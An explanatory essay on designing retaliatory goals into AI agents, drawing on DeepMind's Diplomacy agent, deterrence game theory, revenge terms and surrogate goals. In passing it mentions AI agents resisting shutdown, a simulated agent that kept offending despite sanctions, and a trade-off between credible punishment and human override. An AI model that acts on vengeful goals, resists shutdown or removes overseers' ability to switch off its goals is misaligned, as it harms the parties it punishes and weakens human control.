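# Building Retaliation into the Goals of AI Agents

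## What it means for an agent to change its goal in retaliation

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), by Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a program that plays Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and broken promises. The program chooses moves to raise its own chance of winning. If another player breaks an agreement with it, it also chooses moves to lower that player's chance for the rest of the game.

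A punitive goal change is a switch that a designer builds into an agent so that, after a perceived wrong, the agent's objective gives value to another party's loss. A designer might want this because AI systems already trade and bid against one another, and an agreement between two of them is worth little if either can break it without consequence. People have dealt with the same problem through courts, reputation and revenge. Whether it is sensible to copy revenge into software is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on what exactly the designer copies.

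### Objective, policy, sanction, deterrence

An agent's objective is the quantity it acts to maximise. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and reward, the objective is normally the expected sum of the agent's rewards. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as one case of maximising expected utility. A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Two agents with different objectives can follow the same policy for a long time and begin to act differently only when circumstances change. In the Diplomacy program, the objective of player *i* is *V*ᵢ, an estimate of that player's probability of winning.

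A sanction is any response that makes a rule breaker worse off, from refusing to deal with them to burning down their house. If it also makes the punisher worse off, it is costly punishment.

Deterrence prevents a wrong by making a party expect punishment for it, and that party need not be the one that was punished before. The review *Punishment* distinguishes changing the target's behaviour from general deterrence, which discourages any potential partner from doing wrong. It describes a two-player helping game in which donors were more likely to cooperate with partners who had a reputation for punishing. Deterrence also requires a sanction that sets back the target's objective. Punishment in Diplomacy meets this requirement because it lowers the target's probability of winning, and winning is all that the other programs pursue.

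### Three designs that look alike

Suppose a player attacks a partner it had promised to leave alone, and the partner turns hostile. At least three agent designs could produce that response, and an observer who saw only a few moves would struggle to tell them apart.

The mildest form of retaliation is refusal. Kramár and colleagues built an agent, the Binary Negotiator, that refuses to deal with a deviator, meaning a party that breaks an agreement it has made. For the rest of the game, the agent makes no proposals to the deviator and declines every proposal from it. It otherwise plays to win, as before. The deviator suffers because it has lost a partner, but the agent places no value on that suffering.

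A punishing rule fixes how an agent responds to another player's actions, regardless of the response's effect. Tit-for-tat, the best-known example, cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and then never cooperates again. An agent following either rule would retaliate even if retaliation no longer hurt the other player.

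The program from the opening, which its designers call a Sanctioning Agent, has a punitive goal. After a breach by player *j*, it ranks its possible moves by *V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ. The punishment weight α is how much the agent values one unit of loss to its target relative to one unit of gain to itself.

A test from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, shows why a goal differs from a rule. They count a system as an agent only if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects. A thermostat fails. Change the heater so that it cools the room, and the existing thermostat carries on exactly as before. Tit-for-tat is a thermostat in this sense. Change Diplomacy so that attacks strengthen their victim, and a Sanctioning Agent with an accurate model of the new rules would stop attacking the deviator and find some other way to hurt it. (The definition is stricter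 than it sounds. Most trained policies fail it too once training stops, because a frozen policy cannot adapt. The Diplomacy program comes closer to passing because it simulates the results of its moves afresh each turn.)

An agent with a punitive goal finds punishments through optimisation. The Sanctioning Agent samples candidate moves, simulates the next turn under each one and picks the move with the best score. After a breach, it runs the same search with a different score, so nobody at DeepMind had to specify what a good punishment in Diplomacy looks like. The agent also uses the new score when weighing which agreements to enter with third parties, so a pact that hurts the deviator now rates higher.

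This search is narrow because it draws its candidates from a frozen policy trained for ordinary play and simulates only one turn ahead. An agent with more options and a longer horizon would find more punishments, some of which would surprise the designer. To know which punishments a goal will produce, the designer has to predict what the search will find, whereas a rule states its punishments explicitly.

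### Punishing as a means and punishing as an end

People punish to prevent further offences and because they want the offender to suffer, usually for both reasons at once. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate these motives. Under its informal definition, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to collect it. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect. Means also count as intended, so a robot that resists shutdown in order to finish fetching the coffee intends to resist.

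When applied to retaliation, the test classifies refusal the same way as Alice's car. If the deviator's loss were guaranteed by some other route, the refusing agent would still refuse, because it was avoiding a bad partner. An agent that punishes intends the loss, whether it punishes as a means or as an end. These two cases can be distinguished by asking what the agent would do if everyone were guaranteed to keep their agreements from now on, whatever it did. An agent that punishes as a means would stop, because punishment would no longer serve a purpose, while one that punishes as an end would continue.

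In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) ran a similar test on people. Participants could pay to punish someone who would never learn of the punishment, so it could not change that person's future conduct. Both victims and observers often paid to punish.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, draw the same line for AI systems. They call an agent vengeful if it intrinsically values harming those it perceives to have wronged it, as distinct from deciding to punish for instrumental reasons. They treat vengefulness as a kind of spite, a terminal preference for frustrating the preferences of others, at least under some conditions. The Sanctioning Agent fits that description from the moment of a breach. Its designers obtained the deterrence they wanted by making punishment an end in itself for the agent, whose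 formula *V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ has no term for anyone's future honesty. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, called the result "an opponent with a grudge". The word is apt because this agent punishes on the last turn as readily as on the tenth, and a grudge, in this sense, is a punitive goal that continues when punishing no longer deters anything or when the wrongdoer has repaired the wrong.

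### Five choices for the designer

Anyone who builds a punitive goal settles five things, deliberately or by default.

The trigger is the observed event that sets off the change. In Diplomacy it is clearly defined. A contract lists the actions each side may take next turn, and any other action is a breach. Under a peace contract, for instance, a player may not move a unit into a province that its partner occupies. All players reveal their moves, so it is clear who did what, though the reason can still be in doubt. One of the deviators that Kramár and colleagues tested calculates when a breach will benefit it, while another merely ignores its contracts, and both set off the same response. Outside a board game, the facts are also less clear. A late payment may be a betrayal, a bank holiday or a fault in somebody else's software. A trigger that does not distinguish between these will lead to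 misattribution, which means treating an accident, a misreading or another party's act as a deliberate betrayal by the target.

The Sanctioning Agent targets only the deviator. If several players have broken agreements with it, the program subtracts α times the value of each, so with three deviators and α = 1, its own value is only one of four equally weighted terms in its goal. A designer could also have the agent target the deviator's allies or its whole group. For an AI agent that runs in many copies or acts for a company, it is not obvious who the target should include.

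The punishment weight, α, sets how much of its own chance of winning the agent will give up to reduce the deviator's. Suppose one move leaves the agent with a 20% chance of winning and the deviator with 30%, and another leaves them with 17% and 22%. At α = 0, the agent takes the first move. At α = 1, the value DeepMind used, the moves score −10 and −5, so the agent takes the second, giving up three percentage points of its own chance to take eight from the deviator's. The agent switches moves at α = 3/8. As α grows without limit, the agent's own chance of winning stops affecting its decision.

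A punishment can have a time limit, a condition for release, both or neither. The Sanctioning Agent punishes until the game is over, and nothing the deviator does can end it sooner. That is tolerable in a board game because the game ends, but an agent in a market may operate indefinitely, and so might its punishment. Compensation, a return to cooperation, evidence of a mistake or an order from a human overseer could each end the punishment. The designer has to specify these conditions in advance, because an agent that now values the target's loss has no reason of its own to look for them.

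### Two games

Most of the theory and many of the experiments on retaliation use two simple games. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) gives the conventional payoffs, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980. The row player's points come first.

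| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game changes how much a player can gain by defecting, because the other player can retaliate in later rounds. Axelrod's first tournament ran 200 rounds per pairing, so two constant cooperators score 600 points each and two constant defectors score 200 each. A constant defector scores 1,000 against a player who never retaliates. Against grim trigger, it scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, for a total of 204. Tit-for-tat also holds a constant defector to 204, but it punishes a single defection far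 less severely. A player who defects only in the first round is punished in the second and scores 5 + 0 + 198 × 3 = 599, one point less than by always cooperating.

In this game, an agent with a punitive goal and α = 1 counts its own points minus the other player's. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 − 3 = 0 per round and mutual defection is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is still better for the agent when α is below 1, but mutual defection is better when α is above 1.

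The public goods game moves the problem from pairs to groups. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 to every player, whoever contributed it, so it is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four put in everything, each ends with 32. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014) uses the same numbers to show the temptation to free-ride. If one player puts in nothing while the other three put in everything, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

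In the punishment stage that follows, the players see what each of them contributed, and each may assign up to ten punishment points to any other. Each point removes a tenth of what the target earned in the first stage. One point costs the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. If each of the three contributors spends 1 token on punishing the free-rider, the free-rider's 44 tokens fall to 30.8, less than contributing would have earned. If only one contributor punishes, that player needs three points to make the same reduction, pays 4 tokens and finishes with 20, which is what everyone would have had with no project at all. Fehr and Gächter note that a purely selfish player in a one-off encounter will therefore never punish. A free-rider who expects the others to be selfish has no reason to expect punishment.

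### Three views

Some people would build retaliation into agents, as Kramár and colleagues did. They argue that cooperation between agents requires it, because agents that keep their word otherwise lose to agents that break theirs. Others would allow only limited and forgiving punishment, in the spirit of Axelrod, who credited tit-for-tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". A third group thinks designers should keep punitive goals out of agents and leave sanctions to institutions such as courts, contracts and liability law.

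People do not fit neatly into these groups. Kramár and colleagues themselves mention courts and reputation systems as alternatives worth trying, and Macé and colleagues, who want less spite in AI systems, still want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. They worry partly that training may produce vengeful motives that nobody asked for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise lists vengefulness among the dispositions that evolution plausibly selected for in humans, and discusses competition as a source of undesirable dispositions in AI agents. Rapoport and colleagues showed that tit-for-tat's victories depended on the format and scoring of Axelrod's tournament, which weakens the case for his advice but doesn't show that forgiveness is a mistake.

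Institutions may also struggle to deter AI agents with punishment. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that AI agents do not value money or liberty by default, so it is unclear what a fine or a prison term would do to one, and an agent designed to value its own freedom might resist shutdown. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of 57 sanctions and continued to commit crimes. Anchor's profile asked it to create conflict, and its reasoning treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty. The paper proposes aiming courts, contracts and liability at the organisations that run the agents. Retaliation by other agents would have faced the same problem with Anchor, unless they had found some loss that its profile gave it a reason to avoid.

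## Why a punitive goal can deter when a threat cannot

A free-rider is safe among selfish players because they won't punish a wrong that has already happened if doing so leaves them worse off. Game theorists call this general difficulty the credibility problem, and a game with two moves shows it. An attacker decides whether to seize something a defender holds. If it attacks, the defender either yields or retaliates.

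| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 10 |
| Attack, defender yields | 4 | 4 |
| Attack, defender retaliates | −6 | 2 |

The defender wants to keep its 10 points, so it announces that it will retaliate against any attack. If it is attacked anyway, retaliating would leave it with 2 points and yielding would leave it with 4, so a defender that cares only about its own points yields. The announcement doesn't change either side's payoffs, so the attacker can predict that the defender will yield. The attacker expects 4 points from attacking and 0 from holding back, so it attacks.

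Reputation can make a threat credible when the defender will meet many attackers. The defender loses 2 points by retaliating today, but avoids losing 6 for each later attacker that stays away as a result. This only works if later attackers hear about the retaliation. In a single encounter, or the last of a known series, the defender has no future attacks to deter, so retaliating only loses it points and the threat is not credible.

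### Binding oneself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how a party can make a threat believable by giving up the option it would later be tempted to take, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. A deposit can serve the same purpose. Suppose the defender hands 3 points to a third party, who keeps them if the defender yields and otherwise returns them. Yielding would then leave the defender with 1 point and retaliating would leave it with 2, so the attacker stays away and the defender ends up with all 10.

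A deposit needs a third party that both sides trust, but emotions may provide a commitment without one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed this idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (working paper 1984, published 1987). Robert Frank illustrates it in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) with a stolen briefcase. The owner would lose more in wages by going to court than the briefcase is worth, so a thief who expects him to act on that calculation will steal it. The thief will leave it alone if he knows that the owner has a temper and would go to court anyway. The thief has to be able to see the temper, so psychologists who test the theory look at facial expressions. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) review this work and treat smiles and scowls as credible messages.

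Even a bare threat may work between people who already have such tempers. *Credible Threats* (2025) reports an experiment in which some pairs played a game without communicating, while in other pairs one player could send messages. Threats changed players' beliefs and what they expected to earn, led to more costly punishment, and deterred the other player from exploiting the situation. The paper explains this with a model in which anger depends on a person's beliefs, so making a threat can create a commitment to carry it out. An AI agent that maximises only its own points has no anger to make its threats credible, so its designer would have to supply a substitute.

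### Omohundro's revenge term

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that capable AI systems will protect their utility functions, the formulas that rank outcomes for them, from modification. An agent judges any proposed new goal by its present goal, so it will nearly always keep the present one. He allows a few exceptions, including one for an agent that needs to make its threats credible. Such an agent might "add a term which encourages revenge even if it is costly". The opponent must be convinced that the term is there, and Omohundro warns that making the disclosure believable brings further complications. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) credits the exception to Carl Shulman.

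In the attacker-defender game, suppose the defender subtracts α times the attacker's payoff from its own. After an attack, yielding is then worth 4 − 4α to the defender, and retaliating is worth 2 − α(−6), or 2 + 6α. Retaliating is better when 10α is more than 2, so the defender retaliates once α exceeds 0.2. This threshold is the ratio of the two players' losses in their original payoffs, since retaliating instead of yielding lowers the defender's by 2 points and the attacker's by 10. The threshold would be lower if retaliation hurt the defender less or the attacker more.

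An attacker that knows about the term now compares −6 with 0 and stays away. The defender keeps its 10 points and never has to retaliate. By its old objective, the change is worth 6 points, so even an agent that doesn't value revenge could rationally add the term to its goals.

However, it is hard to convince the attacker that the defender has the term. If the attacker assigns this a probability of *q*, it expects 4(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 4 − 10*q* points from attacking, so it holds back only if *q* is above 0.4. A defender without the term would gain just as much from claiming to have it and being believed, so an announcement proves little. The attacker needs evidence that is hard to fake, such as the defender's code or a record of the defender retaliating even when this loses it points.

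The attacker also needs to believe that the punitive term will still be in the agent's objective after the attack. The agent has no reason to delete the term, since retaliation is the better move under its new objective. But an owner who cares only about the defender's points prefers the 4 without retaliation to the 2 with it, and would switch the punitive goal off as soon as an attack had happened. If the attacker expects this, it attacks. Giving such an owner an override therefore brings back the credibility problem, unless the owner has another reason to leave the goal on, such as a reputation to protect. Designers who want both deterrence and human control will have to trade one against the other, and I have seen no version of the proposal that avoids this.

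### Attackers who do not notice

Deterrence fails against an attacker that never learns of the punitive term. Suppose a share *p* of attackers miss it and attack anyway. The defender retaliates and ends with 2 points against each of these, and it gets 10 points when the others are deterred, so its average is 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p*. A defender without the term is always attacked and gets 4, so the term raises the defender's average only if *p* is below 0.75.

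That wide margin depends on retaliation doing the defender little harm. If retaliating left the defender with −20 points instead of 2, the average would be 10 − 30*p*, and the term would benefit the defender only while *p* stayed below 0.2. The margin also leaves out the attacker's losses. Yielding gives the two sides 8 points between them and retaliation gives them −4, so with the term in place their average total is 10 − 14*p*. This exceeds 8 only while *p* is below 1/7, or about 14%. When *p* is between 14% and 75%, the punitive goal benefits the defender but lowers the two sides' combined total. A company choosing an agent for itself would install it, but a regulator who counted both sides' losses would object.

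The calculation also favors the punitive goal because it includes only retaliation for real attacks. In repeated play, errors can set off further rounds of retaliation.

### Whether such preferences survive

Economists have asked why natural selection has not removed people's desire for revenge if taking revenge leaves them worse off. Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997) looks for a Darwinian answer, and a branch of game theory has tried to derive one formally. In its models, individuals choose according to their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how many successors they leave. A preference for revenge can spread if having it changes how others behave.

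Güth and Yaari introduced this method, the indirect evolutionary approach, in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games* (1992). In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995), Güth applied it to retaliating after the damage is done, and argued that individuals with an incentive to reciprocate can be more successful than those without one.

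The attacker-defender game shows why visibility matters. Suppose some defenders have the revenge term and others do not, and each type multiplies according to the points it earns. If attackers can tell the types apart, they attack only the ordinary defenders. The vengeful defenders then earn 10 while the ordinary ones earn 4, so the vengeful type spreads.

Now suppose that attackers cannot tell which defenders are vengeful, and decide based on the vengeful share of the population. While that share is below 40%, they attack everyone. Ordinary defenders earn 4, vengeful ones earn 2, and the vengeful type dies out. Above 40%, attackers leave everyone alone and both types earn 10, so the vengeful defenders protect the ordinary ones too. But some attackers still attack by mistake, and each mistaken attack takes 2 more points from a vengeful defender than from an ordinary one. The vengeful share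 therefore slowly falls below 40%, and the attacks resume.

The general results support the same conclusion. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that purely self-interested preferences can be unstable when everyone sees everyone else's preferences. When preferences are hidden, self-interest is stable in almost any standard setting, provided that the society forms many subgroups. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), let players observe an opponent's preferences always, never or with some probability in between. A stable outcome must be efficient if preferences are always visible, and must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game if they never are, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing only its own choice. Deterrence can be such an equilibrium, since a plan to retaliate doesn't reduce the defender's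 payoff while nobody attacks, but blunders gradually weaken it. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the analysis to games in which the two sides have different roles, as attackers and defenders do.

Realistically, opponents will see an AI agent's goals only in part, and the effect depends on the kind of information they get. Dekel and colleagues found that even a very small chance of seeing an opponent's true preferences can destabilize an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable if preferences were hidden. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that signals that reveal almost nothing do not have this effect, however often they arrive. So an occasional full inspection of an agent's code could matter more than frequent vague hints about its character.

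Two later papers limit the conclusions these models support. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences private but let similar individuals meet more often than they would by chance. A mixture of selfishness and morality proved stable, where morality means doing what would be right if everyone did the same. Hidden preferences therefore need not lead to pure selfishness, but this mixture is quite different from a taste for revenge. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises a more basic objection. The models usually assume that agents play an equilibrium given their preferences, and dropping that restriction on their strategies can undermine the findings. The objection also applies to designing agents. A defender that could visibly bind itself to the rule "retaliate if attacked" would deter an attacker just as well as one that wanted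 revenge, so the case for a goal over a rule depends on situations being too varied for a designer to list in advance.

### Extortion and clashing commitments

The same arithmetic applies when the agent with the revenge term is the one making the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortioner, Alice, who announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $400. If he refuses to leave, an ordinary Alice has no reason to spend the $100, so Bob can ignore the threat. But if Alice has a punitive goal that treats his refusal as a wrong, running the advertisements is worth −100 + 400α to her, where α is the weight she puts on his loss. If α exceeds 0.25, she will run them, so Bob has to take the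 threat seriously.

Alice's goal differs from the defender's only in its trigger. A designer can try to exclude extortion by letting only a broken agreement trigger the change, as in the Diplomacy program. That helps, though an agent could still use threats to extract the agreement. Extortion is harder to exclude when the trigger is broader. For example, a supplier that refuses further deliveries until it gets a higher price might be extorting its customer or just bargaining. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade.

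Baumann also points out that a goal of punishing extortionists makes their threats less profitable, which gives extortionists a reason to punish anyone who adopts the goal. He does not consider this decisive and thinks such goals may still be valuable, but a defender cannot assume that others will passively accept its commitment.

Deterrence can also fail when both sides have punitive goals. Suppose an earlier quarrel has activated one in the attacker, with a weight of 1, the value DeepMind used. Holding back is worth 0 − 10 = −10 to the attacker, because the defender keeps everything. Attacking and suffering certain retaliation is worth −6 − 2 = −8, so it attacks even though it knows the defender will retaliate. Any weight above 0.75 would have the same effect. The defender then retaliates as designed, and both sides receive their lowest possible payoffs, −6 for the attacker and 2 for the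 defender, even though each made the best choice under its own objective.

The collision can happen without a prior quarrel. If the defender visibly commits to retaliating before the attacker has committed to anything, the attacker does not attack. If the attacker first commits to attacking whatever happens, an ordinary defender does better to yield. Each side therefore gains by committing early, but if both commit before seeing the other's commitment, they again end with −6 and 2. Making commitments easier to read reduces this danger, but it also increases the reward for committing first.

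### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is also a designed change to what an agent wants, but it tries to make a threat harmless if carried out rather than to prevent it. In Baumann's example, an agent that cares about survival adds a strong, otherwise pointless wish to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortioner can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses and the extortioner follows through, the only result is a platinum sphere. Baumann also describes a dormant version that becomes active only when someone makes a threat, which, like a punitive goal change, needs a reliable trigger.

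In the advertising case, Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice is as likely to get her way as before, and carrying out the threat costs her the same, but Bob's possible loss falls from $400 to nothing. Because Alice loses nothing, she has less reason to resist this goal than a punitive one. She is, however, indifferent between the two threats, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could also commit to giving in slightly less often to the advertising threat.

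Researchers tested whether agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be made to respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. Each of the 101 scenarios pairs an ordinary threat with a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing, threatening to spread damaging rumours in the first version and to burn its own money in the second. Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. The model detects a money-burning threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version in a fresh context, where it cannot tell that the real threat was harmless and so cannot take it less seriously. Further training GPT-3.5 on example responses matched the desired behaviour slightly better,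 but with more side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody had made a threat, the trained model's behaviour shifted by about 9%, compared with 1–5% under the three-step method.

The experiment used old models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and tested only the target's behavior. No threatener had to choose which threat to make, so the results do not show that threateners would switch to threatening the surrogate.

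Credibility is the main obstacle to using surrogate goals. People and programs usually infer what an agent values from what it does, but a good surrogate goal should not affect what the agent does until someone makes a threat. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, describes this as a tension between credibility and non-interference. If an agent's surrogate goal is to prevent platinum spheres, visibly using resources to prevent them makes the agent more believable but less useful. He suggests building AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone, and Omohundro's revenge term would need the same transparency. Private information creates a second problem, because a threatener may know that the original target is easier to attack than the agent's designer assumed. Making the surrogate a more attractive target would correct for this but weaken the agent's bargaining position.

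Surrogate goals may also fail against an opponent with a punitive goal. An extortioner that wants Bob's market will accept burning money as a substitute for harming him, because the threat is only a means of getting the market. If Bob's actual losses are part of Alice's goal, burning $100 achieves nothing for her, so she will buy the advertisements instead.

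## Mathematical models of mistaken retaliation and feuds

A defender whose threats deter every attack will never retaliate unless it mistakes an honest act for an attack. It may then punish a party that kept its word. If that party hits back, the two may enter a feud, in which each side retaliates for the other's last punishment. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their models show how quickly strict rules break down and how much a more forgiving rule exposes its user to exploitation.

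### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose a buyer's agent expects a delivery on Monday. By Tuesday it has no record of one and concludes that the supplier has cheated. But the supplier may have made a mistake, such as sending the lorry to an old address. The agent may have misread the situation because its own stock system failed to log the goods when they arrived. Or it may be blaming the supplier for goods that a haulier stole on the way.

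After a slip, the supplier usually knows it made a mistake, so it can accept some punishment without retaliating. After a misreading, it knows it delivered, so any punishment looks like an unprovoked attack. Punishing the supplier for the haulier's theft looks just as unprovoked and leaves the thief free to steal again.

Boyd and Mathew (2021) classify errors by whether the party that erred knows about it. A supplier that never learns it delivered to the wrong address will react to punishment as if the buyer had mistaken a good delivery for a bad one. They argue that such disagreements are common because contracts leave a lot unsaid and people judge their own conduct kindly. They also cite a sample of 92 joint ventures, of which only 32 were still running after seven years, though ventures close for many reasons besides misunderstanding.

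### How strict rules break down

Suppose two grim-trigger players each defect by accident in 1% of rounds. The chance that at least one slips in a given round is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so on average they cooperate for about 50 rounds before the first slip ends cooperation for good. In a 200-round match, fewer than 2% of pairs would reach the end without a breakdown, and the average player would score about 300 points instead of 600.

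Two agents with a punitive goal that has α = 1 and no release condition, like the one DeepMind gave its Diplomacy agent, would also cooperate for only about 50 rounds. Once triggered, the goal makes defecting worth 5 points more to the agent than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

Mistakes do less damage under tit-for-tat. If one player defects by mistake while both are cooperating, the other copies the defection in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points per round. The next mistake is equally likely to leave both players defecting, if the one due to cooperate defects, or both cooperating, if the one due to defect cooperates. A mistake in either of those states starts the alternation again.

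These spells all last equally long on average, and every second one is an alternation. Over a long game, the players therefore spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and a quarter in each of the two outcomes where only one player defects. Each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, down from 3.

The error rate does not affect this result, since rarer slips only make the spells longer. This is why *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically however low the noise. The rate does matter in a short match, because the players start out cooperating. With 1% slips over 200 rounds, two tit-for-tat players average about 2.46 points. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports a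 similarly abrupt effect in evolving populations. Among rules that respond with certainty to the other player's last move, repeated play stopped favouring cooperation as soon as the model included any error.

Tit-for-tat became known for its success in tournaments without noise, where each program's chosen move was always the one played. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, a version of tit-for-tat that can break out of alternating defections, won 31%. Several lesser-known entries did well when noise was added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament run by Donninger in which each move had a 10% chance of being altered. Tit-for-tat finished sixth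 out of 21, behind a variant that retaliates only after two defections in a row. People playing noisy versions of the game often show similar patience.

### When most punishments hit the innocent

An agent that always acts as it intends can still punish innocent parties, because its betrayal detector makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of dealings are betrayals, and the detector flags 95% of these but also 2% of honest dealings. Out of 10,000 dealings, it flags 95 of the 100 betrayals and 198 of the 9,900 honest dealings. If the agent punishes after every flag, about two thirds of its 293 punishments fall on innocent parties.

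Even with a small error rate, that detector produces many false alarms because honest dealings outnumber betrayals 99 to 1. Successful deterrence increases the share of punishments that hit the innocent. If fear of punishment cuts betrayals to 0.1% of dealings, that share is about 95%. At the original 1% betrayal rate, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest dealings for most punishments to hit actual betrayers.

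The harm also depends on how long each punishment lasts. An honest partner has a 2% risk of setting off a false alarm in each dealing, so by the 35th dealing more than half of honest partners will have set off at least one. If punishment never ends, the agent will by then be hostile to most of its honest partners.

A second check can reduce mistaken punishment. Suppose the agent refers each flagged dealing to an arbitrator who is right 80% of the time, and punishes only if the arbitrator agrees. It would then punish 76 of the 95 betrayals and about 40 of the 198 honest dealings, so the share of punishments that fall on the innocent drops to about a third. However, 19 detected betrayals would go unpunished. This calculation assumes that the arbitrator's mistakes are independent of the detector's. An arbitrator who consults the same faulty stock system will repeat the error.

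Blaming the wrong party also weakens deterrence, which depends on how much more likely a party is to be punished if it cheats than if it doesn't. Suppose one of four hauliers steals something each day, and the agent always punishes one of them, choosing correctly 40% of the time. The thief has a 40% chance of punishment, but each of the others still has a 20% chance. Stealing therefore raises a haulier's chance of punishment by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty must be more than five times the gain from stealing to deter it. If the agent guesses at random, a haulier has a 25% chance of punishment whether or not it is the thief, so no penalty deters theft.

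The same problem arises when cooperation depends on reputation. In the model in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), cooperation is stable only if it improves a player's reputation enough, compared with defecting, to make up for what the player gives up by cooperating. Errors in acting, perceiving and judging all affect that comparison.

### Forgiving some offences

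Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates. After a defection it retaliates only some of the time, and otherwise cooperates with probability *g*. Molander worked out how large *g* can be before the other player gains by exploiting it. Write *T* for the temptation payoff (5 points here), *R* for the reward for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for the payoff from mutual defection (1) and *S* for the payoff of a lone cooperator (0). The limit is

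*g* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}.

The first term protects against an occasional defection. Defecting once gains a player *T* − *R* = 2 points. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, which costs the defector *R* − *S* = 3 points. The defection doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, so *g* can be at most 1/3. The second term protects against constant defection, which earns 5*g* + 1(1 − *g*) points a round. This exceeds the 3 points from cooperating only when *g* is above 1/2. The smaller limit applies, so the agent can safely forgive a third of defections. (The Stanford Encyclopedia prints 25% for these payoffs, but its own formula gives one third.)

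With this much forgiveness, each defection in a chain has a one-in-three chance of going unanswered, so a slip leads to two retaliations on average before the players cooperate again. Two such players with a 1% slip rate average about 2.97 points a round. The philosopher Patrick Grim reports that when Nowak and Sigmund (1992) simulated populations with random errors, generous tit-for-tat eventually prevailed over the strict version.

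Forgiveness works for both slips and misreadings because the forgiving player doesn't need to know what went wrong. It can also end a feud that began with blaming the wrong party, though it doesn't identify the real culprit. An agent has to choose at random which defections to forgive. If it predictably forgave every third one, its partner could wait for the turn when defecting would go unpunished.

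### Contrition

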